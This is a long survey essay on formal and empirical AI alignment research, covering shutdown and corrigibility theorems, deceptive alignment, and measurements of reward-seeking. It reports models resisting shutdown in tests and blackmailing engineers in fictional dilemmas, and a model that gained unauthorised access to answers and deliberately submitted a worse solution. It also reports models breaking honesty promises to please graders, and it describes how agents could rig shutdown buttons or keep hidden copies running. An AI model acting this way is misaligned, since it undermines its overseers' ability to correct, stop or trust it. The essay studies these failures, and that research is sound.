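A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist correction now. Suppose that in the off-switch example the human errs 10% of the time, and the robot could disable the switch, investigate the action alone and then decide with a 5% chance of error. Investigating alone is worth 0.53, compared with 0.46 for waiting for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their model, the human is the robot's only source of information.

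Making the machine's uncertainty permanent doesn't help. If the machine can't learn anything about the right goal from human behaviour, it has no reason to defer to people. It will act on the average of the possible goals, just as it would on a single fixed goal. For example, a machine that can never learn whether people want paperclips or staples might make both.

One reply is that fading deference is often correct. A machine that really knows what people want should guard against their mistakes, as the car does with the toddler. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Smitha Milli and colleagues found that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot can serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal orders. The off switch may also stay useful after the machine has learned the goal, because people may know a fact about the world that the machine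 doesn't.

The reply works if learning leads the machine to the right goal. According to the MIRI essay, a prior that made this happen would solve most of the problem, but nobody knows how to write one. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so it has a reason to listen to people about that, but not about whether they want paperclips.

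The dispute is therefore about whether the machine's prior has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some probability to what people actually value. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction about possibilities that its prior includes. If the prior leaves out what people value, more evidence will make the machine confident in a wrong answer and resistant to correction.

### Values and mistakes look the same

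A machine can't find the right prior by studying behaviour alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Let $\pi$ be a person's policy, which specifies what they do in every situation. An explanation of the policy is a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is what the person values and $p$ is a "planner", a rule that turns values into behaviour. The pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$. Every policy has at least these explanations:

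- The person values doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour anyway.
- The person values the opposite of what they seem to value, and always chooses badly.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule these out. Any pair that fits must reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The first two explanations need only that description and a few extra instructions. A simplicity prior therefore gives no reason to favour the true explanation over them.

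In the off-switch game, this ambiguity affects the error rate $e$. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that its action is good, and the human presses the switch. If the robot assumes the human errs 5% of the time, its confidence drops to 50%. The action is now worth −0.5 on average, so the robot estimates that stopping is better. If it assumes the human errs 30% of the time, its confidence drops only to 89%. The action is still worth about 0.67 on average, so the robot estimates that the shutdown is a mistake. The human's past behaviour can fit both error rates, given different assumptions about what the human wanted.

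Designers therefore have to add an assumption about people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, assume that large mistakes are rarer than small ones. This may well be true, but behaviour alone can't confirm it.

The theorem applies to observers both outside and inside the world, but it causes more trouble for an embedded agent. A person's policy includes how they respond to the machine. If a machine sedates people and they stop complaining, its records of their behaviour could fit either contentment or impairment. A machine that interprets the silence as contentment has a reason to sedate more people. This is a case of the hard wireheading problem, in which an agent can change the judgement it is supposed to satisfy. An embedded machine must also work out which physical events count as a person's choices. For example, someone may hit the off switch because they want the machine to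 stop or because they tripped.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes a related limit. A human and an assistant play many rounds, and in each round the assistant sees the human's action but not the preference behind it. The paper gives learning algorithms for the case where the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins. It also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist well when preferences can adapt to what happens in the game. A real assistant is likely to face such preferences, since its advice can change what people want.

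### Paying the agent not to care

A machine might instead accept correction even when it is sure that its goal is right. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. They study the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and set five requirements for a utility function:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
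- It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- Any subagents and successors it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal, $U_N$.

The obvious design is to use $U_N$ until someone presses the button and then switch to a utility function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. But if the reward is too small, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too large, the agent will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful to alarm its programmers.

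Soares and colleagues try to balance the two with a variation on Armstrong's method of utility indifference. They add a correction $f(a_1)$ to $U_S$, which depends on the agent's first action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1].$$

The correction adds to the agent's utility whatever it would expect to lose if someone pressed the button, and subtracts whatever it would expect to gain, so the agent expects the same utility either way. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't accept any loss in $U_N$ just to change the chance of a press.

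But this version of the method fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown, because the correction offsets that danger for the agent. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, which can lead them to take bad gambles.

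The agent that Soares and colleagues describe also has an incentive to manage the news. Before it knows whether the button will be pressed, it chooses its action as if it were certain that the button won't be. Suppose its normal goal gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because the button can then stay unpressed only if the coin lands heads. So it builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely.

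This resembles evidential decision theory, and Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. An agent that asked what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button would find that the coin still lands tails half the time, so it would gain nothing from the arm. Counterfactual reasoning wouldn't fix the problem with successors, which comes from the compensation itself.

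Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for manipulation would work either, because an agent that gains by deceiving its programmers would look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread, instead of changing the heating coil.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer for agents that can reason about preserving their own utility functions. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and that the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of it. This incentive addresses the worry that an agent will neglect its own safeguards, but the guarantee doesn't cover universes with forces strong enough to break them.

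### Why useful agents care about the button

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems that apply to a wider range of agents than expected utility maximisers. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. If it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof assumes that:

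- the agent thinks at least one step ahead;
- its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available;
- it prefers a higher chance of an outcome it prefers, and doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes it is indifferent between;
- it doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button.

The second theorem shows that useful agents will usually have such preferences. It assumes complete preferences, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts when the lives are the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long one with three, it must prefer a long life with four facts to a short one with three. By the same reasoning,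 it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

According to the third theorem, even a slightly patient agent will sometimes give up some of its earnings to control the button. Suppose it is indifferent between earning 6 now and then shutting down, and earning 6 now and 2 later. If it would rather earn 5 now and 4 later than 6 now and 2 later, it also prefers 5 now and 4 later to earning 6 now and then shutting down. So it will give up one unit now to prevent a later press. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

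*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting down, to make use of its preference for having its shutdown button pressed. The AI runs inside two nested boxes, and it can press the button itself if it escapes the inner one. The paper gives a tentative theorem that this is safe if the AI always becomes able to escape the inner box before it becomes dangerous. The approach depends on the AI's abilities growing without sudden jumps, the AI pressing the button at once, and its developers heeding the warning.

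### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own solution, in a companion paper also called *The Shutdown Problem*, is to give up complete preferences. The agent would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent, because an indifferent agent would prefer either option if it were slightly improved. Someone who can't choose between becoming a surgeon and becoming a violinist probably won't decide because of an extra \$100 in one salary.

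Suppose an agent makes 2 paperclips if it shuts down early and 6 if it shuts down late. If it cooperates, it has a 90% chance of an early shutdown. Resisting reduces this to 10%, but the agent then makes one fewer paperclip whether it shuts down early or late. An ordinary maximiser expects $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 6 = 2.4$ paperclips from cooperating and $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.6$ from resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each shutdown time. Cooperating gives 2 paperclips instead of 1 if shutdown is early and 6 instead of 5 if it is late, so the agent cooperates, even though its only goal is to make paperclips.

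This argument applies only if some way of cooperating leaves the agent better off than resisting in lives of at least one length and worse off in none. It doesn't rule out accidental resistance, such as building a factory on top of the button because the site is convenient. The agent may also take surviving an attempt at resistance as evidence that it is powerful and will make many more paperclips. Resisting would then look better than cooperating in a long life, so the argument wouldn't apply.

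John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with incomplete preferences make choices that needlessly leave them worse off. For example, an agent with no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly worse version of A, might trade A for B and then B for the worse A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* responds with theorems about how such agents can avoid this, for instance by remembering what they have given up and refusing to end up with anything worse.

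Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a different objection. He describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in grid worlds where a button could lengthen the game. The agents learned to choose nearly at random between short and long games and to collect almost as many coins as possible in each. But if a short game offered one coin and a long game offered 100, such an agent would average about 50, while an ordinary agent would always choose the long game and collect 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss, and designers would have to decide whether being able to shut the agent down is worth it.

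Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's first theorem supports predictions of catastrophe. When people ask a machine to shut down, their request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, as in the off-switch game. A machine that cares about people's wishes also wouldn't be indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad adds that an agent can sometimes disobey without being dangerous, as his dog does. The theorem shows what follows from an agent's preferences, not which preferences a machine will have, so these arguments don't refute it. But anyone who predicts that a machine will resist shutdown has to explain why it would care so little about the request.

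Tests on language models are inconclusive. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, so unclear instructions probably explain much of it. The task also involved no serious harm, and these models are now well behind the best ones.

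### Putting obedience first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. With the "non-Archimedean" utilities of its title, no amount of one good can outweigh another. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a similar ranking. His agent maximises

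$$U_A = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i U_i, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0.$$

The terms reward, from highest weight to lowest, waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that the lower terms can't outweigh the higher ones. For example, the weights could be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, with task utility between −1 and 1. Waiting scores 1 on the first term and acting without approval scores −1, which gives waiting a weighted advantage of 20. The truthfulness, caution and task terms can give acting an advantage of at most $12 + 5 + 2 = 19$, and the switch term can't add to it because waiting leaves the switch as it was, so the agent waits.

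The deference of Nayebi's agent doesn't fade as it learns, unlike deference in the off-switch game. The agent waits even if it is 95% sure that its action is good and the human errs 30% of the time, even though acting would then be worth about 0.85 to the human and waiting only about 0.64. It also waits regardless of what it and the human each know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players who each see only part of the situation. Nayebi reports its finding that giving the human more information can make an ordinary assistant less willing to wait, because a proposal to act is itself informative.

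The proof for a single decision is sound but unsurprising, since the largest term directly rewards the behaviour the proof guarantees. Nayebi also shows that an obedient agent needn't be beneficial. To guarantee that people are no worse off on average, he assumes that they switch the agent off whenever its action would do more harm than shutdown, and that shutdown itself is harmless on average.

His theorem for agents that make many decisions is much weaker than it looks. It allows small errors in the learned terms and in planning, but it requires three safety margins to exceed

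$$\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible weighted total. One of the margins is at most $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$ because it includes the four largest weights. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, which means that $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. The agent has to value the next turn at less than a ninth of the present one. The bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly over time. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and ten turns, it multiplies the errors by more than a billion. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for an agent that plans ahead.

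Nayebi requires every agent that his agent creates to inherit the same five terms. If an attacker rewrites one of these agents, no general method can determine whether it will ever misbehave. The rewritten agent could run an arbitrary program and do something forbidden if the program halts, so a method that predicted the behaviour of every such agent would solve the halting problem. Checking an agent for a limited number of steps is feasible, but does not guarantee how it will behave afterwards.

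### When the agent can't point to itself

Most of these results also hold for a dualistic agent. The off-switch game, the indifference theorems, Thornley's theorems and Nayebi's result for a single decision need only a button in the environment and an agent that chooses between actions. None of them requires the agent to model its own code. Thornley's first theorem assumes that the agent predicts what it would choose next, but a dualistic agent that plans ahead does this too.

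Embeddedness matters once the agent can change itself or build other agents. Holtman's safety layer and Nayebi's rule of inheritance both address this case. Tiling theorems could help an obedient agent trust its successors, but only if it wants them to be obedient too. An agent with the version of utility indifference that Soares and colleagues studied won't give up anything to make them obedient.

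Shutdown is also harder to define for an embedded agent. Someone can switch off Alexei, the video-game player, just by taking away his controller. A machine like Emmy may have put up half a building with cranes it controls. Soares and colleagues ask whether it should stop the cranes at once, which could endanger people nearby, or stay partly active for days to dismantle what it has built. According to the MIRI essay on deference, a machine could also let people switch off its original hardware while a hidden copy keeps running elsewhere, so the shutdown button would work as specified without stopping the agent.

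## Can a goal from a formal model be put into a trained system?

Each of these models specifies its agent's goal explicitly. AIXI has a sum of rewards, Dewey's agent has a function $U$, and Thornley's has preferences between lives of the same length. If designers found the right goal, they could write it into the model. The most capable AI systems have no separate part that specifies a goal. They are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first train a network to predict text, then adjust its weights so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. They don't write a utility function into the weights, and nobody knows how to read one out of them. So even if designers specified a goal perfectly, they might have no way to put it into such a system.

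It can still influence the network through training. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task and a grader, often another program, gives the result a reward $R$. In one of the simplest methods, training then changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ after history $h$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. AIXI compares future rewards when it chooses an action, whereas this method uses the reward only to scale a change to the weights, and the network may never receive it as an input. Designers could use a formal goal to calculate $R$,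 but the trained network might pursue something else.

### Goals that training happens to produce

Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed this worry into a general argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search for weights that score well on some objective. The network it finds may itself be an optimiser, which searches for actions that serve a goal of its own. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the network's own goal matches the training objective. Achieving outer alignment doesn't ensure inner alignment, because training scores what the network does, so two goals that lead to the same actions get the same score.

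Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simple case in 2022. They rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. The reward was correct, but it didn't determine which of the two goals the agent would learn.

Hubinger and colleagues also described a more dangerous possibility, deceptive alignment. Suppose a system has the wrong goal, that goal covers what happens after training, and the system predicts that training will change it if it misbehaves. It expects 100 more training tasks and then 10,000 unsupervised ones, and each task it does its own way scores 1 under its goal. Misbehaving at once would score about 1 in total, because training would then change the system, while behaving well until training ends would score 10,000. The system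 therefore behaves well throughout training, for the same reason that the realistic agent in the chess example keeps its utility function.

This argument assumes that the network has a fairly unified goal, but it might instead be a collection of habits. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing language models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions and gain or lose influence during training. One pattern might be "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". A system made only of patterns like this has nothing that corresponds to a utility function and no reason to deceive anyone. But a pattern can also be a general way of reasoning, such as working out what would achieve some result and then doing it. If that pattern gained enough influence, the network would behave much more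 like the agents in the formal models.

### Turner and Demski on what reward does

Alex Turner and Demski argued about this in the comments on *Stable Pointers to Value*, Demski's essay on wireheading. Turner holds that reward shapes a system but need not be what the system seeks. A robot that gets reward for clearing up trash could come to care about trash, or tidiness, or nothing in particular. If so, the formal wireheading results apply to agents defined as reward maximisers, and they don't show that a trained system will want to take control of its reward channel.

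Demski replied that designers still have to know what they are trying to train. He also argued that feedback can't rule out a model that tracks the feedback process. Suppose people's feedback matches what they really want in 98% of cases. A model that does what they want earns their approval 98% of the time, while one that predicts their feedback perfectly can earn it every time. Training therefore slightly favours the second model. If the feedback were perfect, both models would earn the same approval, so training still wouldn't favour the one the designers wanted.

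Demski's argument shows that feedback can't exclude such a model, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. The update rule strengthens only what the network already does. If a network never thinks about its grader, training can't reward it for doing so. What it learns first may therefore matter a great deal, as Turner's view suggests. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates this with a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a network's tendencies at the start of reinforcement learning influence which tendencies training strengthens.

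### Measuring whether models seek reward

Researchers can now test part of this dispute empirically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Researchers can't measure this by observing ordinary behaviour, because the grader usually rewards what users want. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well either. When Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried this with a newer model, GPT-5.5, it recognised the test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer.

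So the team changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents reported that the grader favours some feature, such as double quotation marks in code, while users or OpenAI's leadership favour the opposite. For the other copy, the documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then compared $r_1$, the rate at which the feature appeared in the first copy's work, with $r_2$, the rate for the second copy. Their measure is the difference in log-odds,

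$$\ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2},$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. The second authority is necessary because a model that only wanted to please users might assume that they like whatever the grader rewards. The team checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it picked out the right one each time.

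In o3, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, on average across 14 coding evaluations. The balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. Another test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a task:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
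|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplies them by about 68 in the late version. The late version often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the results cover only the kinds of task tested. The results also don't show why a model follows its grader. It might be pursuing approval for its own sake, or trying to avoid changes to some other goal, as in deceptive alignment. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues against assuming the more harmless explanation for o3 and says of whatever o3 is pursuing that "we can't tell what it is".

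*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a small course project, but it supports Turner's view that training with rewards doesn't have to produce a system that seeks them.

Newer models show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also report that Anthropic found internal representations of graders in Claude Fable 5. Suppressing these representations during training changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so they were influencing what it did.

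### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward but not seeking it, because it has no concept of reward. A language model that could fake its test results, but refrains only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

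The second case is more worrying because the model behaves exactly like one with the right goal until it believes that nobody is checking. It is also hard to correct. Developers usually correct a wrong goal by training on situations where it and the right goal lead to different behaviour. That works for the coin, which they can move around the level. But a competent reward-seeker adapts to whatever the new training rewards, so Højmark and colleagues warn that it may learn only which situations are graded and what the graders reward in them.

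A formal specification doesn't remove this problem. Suppose designers used a perfect utility function to grade a network in training. A network whose goal was what the function measures would earn the same rewards as one whose goal was a high score. Their behavior would differ later, if they got a chance to change the function or its inputs. Dewey avoided this by making the function part of how his agent chooses, whereas training only rewards a network for acting as though the function were part of it.

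### Why the tendency might spread

A trained system can do well on many different tasks by learning how to do each one, or by learning to work out what each grader rewards. The second approach, reward-seeking, carries over to new tasks. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. The boundary between the conditions where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

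A simpler calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose reward-seeking begins with probability $p$ on every task, and each use of it that earns extra reward raises its log-odds by $\eta$. A rare strategy gets little practice, so it needs about $1/(\eta p)$ attempts to become common. Suppose also that the network takes $m$ attempts to master a task in the ordinary way, after which reward-seeking has no advantage there. With $n$ different kinds of task, ordinary learning needs $nm$ attempts in total. Reward-seeking therefore becomes common first if

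$$n > \frac{1}{\eta\, p\, m}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $m = 1000$ and $p$ equal to one in 10,000, this takes more than 100 kinds of task. If $p$ is one in a million, it takes more than 10,000. Making the tendency a hundred times rarer at the start therefore helps only until training includes a hundred times as many kinds of task.

This assumes that what the network learns about graders on one task carries over fully to the others, and that ordinary skills don't carry over at all. Ordinary skills do carry over, which would make reward-seeking less likely to prevail. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including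 reward-seeking.

A network that does well in training could end up seeking something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that training could favour, including seeking reward over a whole training episode and seeking the return on each single action. These motives would lead to similar behaviour in training, but the behaviour could differ afterwards. So designers who find that a model isn't pursuing their goal can't assume they know what goal it has instead.

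Developers can try to influence which motive training strengthens. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. The exploit then counts as following instructions, which should make training less likely to strengthen a general motive to please graders. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, points out that training might strengthen that motive anyway but tie it to certain situations, and that researchers can't yet predict which will happen. OpenAI has studied training models on a list of good traits, such as admitting uncertainty and staying open to correction. It describes the list as a starting point for research, not as an answer to which values AI should have. Methods like these give developers some control over a model's dispositions but don't let them specify its utility function.

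### Can a model's knowledge of values supply the goal?

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had already made part of the problem easier. People at MIRI had long thought it would be very hard to write a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones by human standards. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could judge most ordinary outcomes about as well as a person, so developers could use its answers as the function even though nobody had written human values down. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was solved.

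Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, replied that the difficulty was always getting values into a machine's preferences, which is different from getting them into what it can predict. MIRI had expected a very intelligent machine to understand people. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had already distinguished understanding a goal from having it.

Later evidence supports the distinction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Such models can readily explain why blackmail is wrong. The scenarios were artificial, so they are poor evidence of how often a deployed model would do this, but they show that knowing a value doesn't guarantee acting on it.

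This reply doesn't refute Barnett's point, which was about specifying a goal, not instilling one. A function that anyone can query is real progress on the requirement to state the goal, even if it isn't written in mathematics. It is weaker on reference, because the model scores a description of an outcome rather than the outcome itself. An agent that controls the description can therefore earn a high score for a bad outcome, just as Soares's agent can put a photograph in front of its camera.

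The model may also fail under heavy optimisation. Suppose an agent considers a million plans, of which 100 are excellent, and the model wrongly rates one in a thousand of the others as excellent. About 1,100 plans then get the top rating, and an agent that picks one of them at random gets a bad plan ten times out of eleven. An evaluator that is nearly always right about ordinary plans can therefore be a poor goal for an agent that searches widely. If developers instead use the model to grade a network during training, the network may learn to seek high ratings.

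### What counts as the agent?

Formal results about self-modification and successors assume that we know which part of the world is the agent. For a language model, there are at least three candidates. One is the weights, a file that can run on many computers at once. Another is the instance, a single run of the weights with its own conversation and memory. The third is the persona, the character that appears in the model's answers.

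A trained system's goal can differ from the one specified in a formal model. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes how a model first learns to imitate many kinds of writer. Further training narrows this range to an assistant, fixing some traits (such as helpfulness) more firmly than others (such as honesty). Reinforcement learning can then change the character again. The same weights can also produce different personas for different prompts.

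*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows that training can produce different personas from the same starting weights. Zhong trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, using rewards from 0 to 9 that it chose for its own answers. All 60 runs began with the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, though half used a different wording for the reward request. The original model always identified itself as Qwen. After training, some versions claimed to be other models, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Another learned to praise its own answer as "complete and well-structured" and give it full marks, a very simple form of wireheading. Zhong calls this a toy project, and such a small model may be much less stable than a large one.

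Which candidate we pick changes what the theorems imply:

- **Correction.** A system has a reason to protect its goal from training only if it cares about what future versions of its weights will do. If it cares only about the present conversation, it gains nothing from deceiving its trainers about later ones, though it may still cheat on the task in front of it.
- **Shutdown.** Ending a conversation stops an instance and leaves the weights intact. Retraining can replace a persona without stopping anything.
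- **Cooperation.** Two instances with the same weights are close to being twins in the prisoner's dilemma, but different prompts may lead them to different moves. An evidential agent would then cooperate only if it expected the moves to match often enough.

No theorem determines which of these a model will treat as itself. Training probably affects this, so developers may have some choice. An agent that identified only with its current conversation would be easier to correct, but it might be careless about what happens after the conversation ends.

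### Where language models resemble the formal agents

MUPI agents are the closest of the formal agents to language models. A MUPI agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts. A language model that has learned to predict transcripts does this too, since a transcript contains both the assistant's words and the replies of users and tools. Meulemans and colleagues therefore see their agents as an appealing theoretical model of AI agents built on foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind current systems. They also note that several AI agents may be copies of the same base model, which is one kind of similarity their theory describes.

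The comparison no longer holds once reinforcement learning begins. A MUPI agent keeps its predictor and uses it to forecast the results of each action. Developers of language-model agents mostly use the trained predictor as a starting point, then adjust it directly towards actions that earned reward. Meulemans and colleagues call this learning retrospective because it repeats what worked in the past, while their agents plan for a future they have predicted. After this training, the probability the network gives to its next word reflects what earned reward as well as how the text is likely to continue. The network may still plan, but the method doesn't require it to plan by the rule that the MUPI theorems assume.

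Developers could leave the predictor as it is and build a separate planner around it that scores each predicted future with an explicit utility function. A formally specified goal could serve as that utility function, and the realistic agent's rule of judging the future by its present utility function could apply directly. However, the predictions would have to describe the things the goal is about, and the planner's search would find plans that score well because of prediction errors as readily as plans that are actually good. Developers would also have to avoid training the whole system on its results, because that could give it dispositions that bypass the planner. This would be a serious restriction, since reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

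## Is there a theory of rational agency to find, and would it come in time?

Developers would give up gains from reinforcement learning to follow a theory only if they had good reason to trust it. Many AI researchers doubt that agent foundations, the usual name for research on formal models of agents, can earn that trust. Some think its models are too idealised to describe real machines. Others doubt that an exact theory of rational agency exists, or think it would come too late to matter.

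### Ideal reasoners and real machines

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, worked with eight academics and several technical advisers to review five results that MIRI considered among its best recent work, including the then-unpublished logical induction. Daniel Dewey, who had proposed the observation-utility maximiser five years earlier, spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that the agenda could do little to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

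Open Philanthropy said its judgement of the agenda's potential was tentative. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions. Open Philanthropy recommended \$500,000 instead of the \$1.5 million a year it had considered. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a further \$3.75 million over three years.

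The main reason for doubt is that AIXI and reflective oracles require impossible amounts of computation. A real machine's faults may come from the shortcuts it takes, which an ideal model leaves out. Some assumptions, such as an oracle that all agents share, would be hard to justify even with unlimited computing power. The objection applies less to some models, such as logical inductors and bounded rational inductive agents, which are computable, though logical inductors are far too slow to use.

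Researchers have also used idealised models to find mistakes before anyone built them into a machine. Soares and colleagues found that their version of utility indifference, a seemingly sensible way to make an agent accept shutdown, would give the agent a reason to rig the shutdown button. An agent doesn't need unlimited computing power to find that plan, so the flaw would matter for any machine that follows the rule and plans well enough.

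Guarantees carry over to real machines less reliably, so the idealised results are better for ruling out designs than for certifying them. A counterexample to a design needs only one case where a capable agent would go wrong, while a guarantee has to cover every shortcut a real machine might take. The theorem that an agent will keep acting on its present goal, for example, assumes perfect optimisation, and Tětek and colleagues showed how much can go wrong without it.

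Some useful theorems don't require an ideal agent. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer describes a 2026 result by Ida Mattsson and colleagues about AI assistants. An assistant that gives the same advice whoever is asking can't both help people with good intentions as much as possible and withhold some of that help from people with bad intentions. For example, someone who wants to upset a coworker can pretend to be the coworker and ask what to watch out for. An assistant that responds only to the words of the request would give the impostor and the real coworker the same answer, however much computing power it had.

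Conitzer also asks whether researchers move too easily between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. Experiments could help connect the two, but in *Agent foundations* Alex Altair (2025) finds it hard to see how they would be relevant to his work. He compares the field to computability theory, which people could develop by thinking about computing machines without collecting more data. He adds that he can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist yet.

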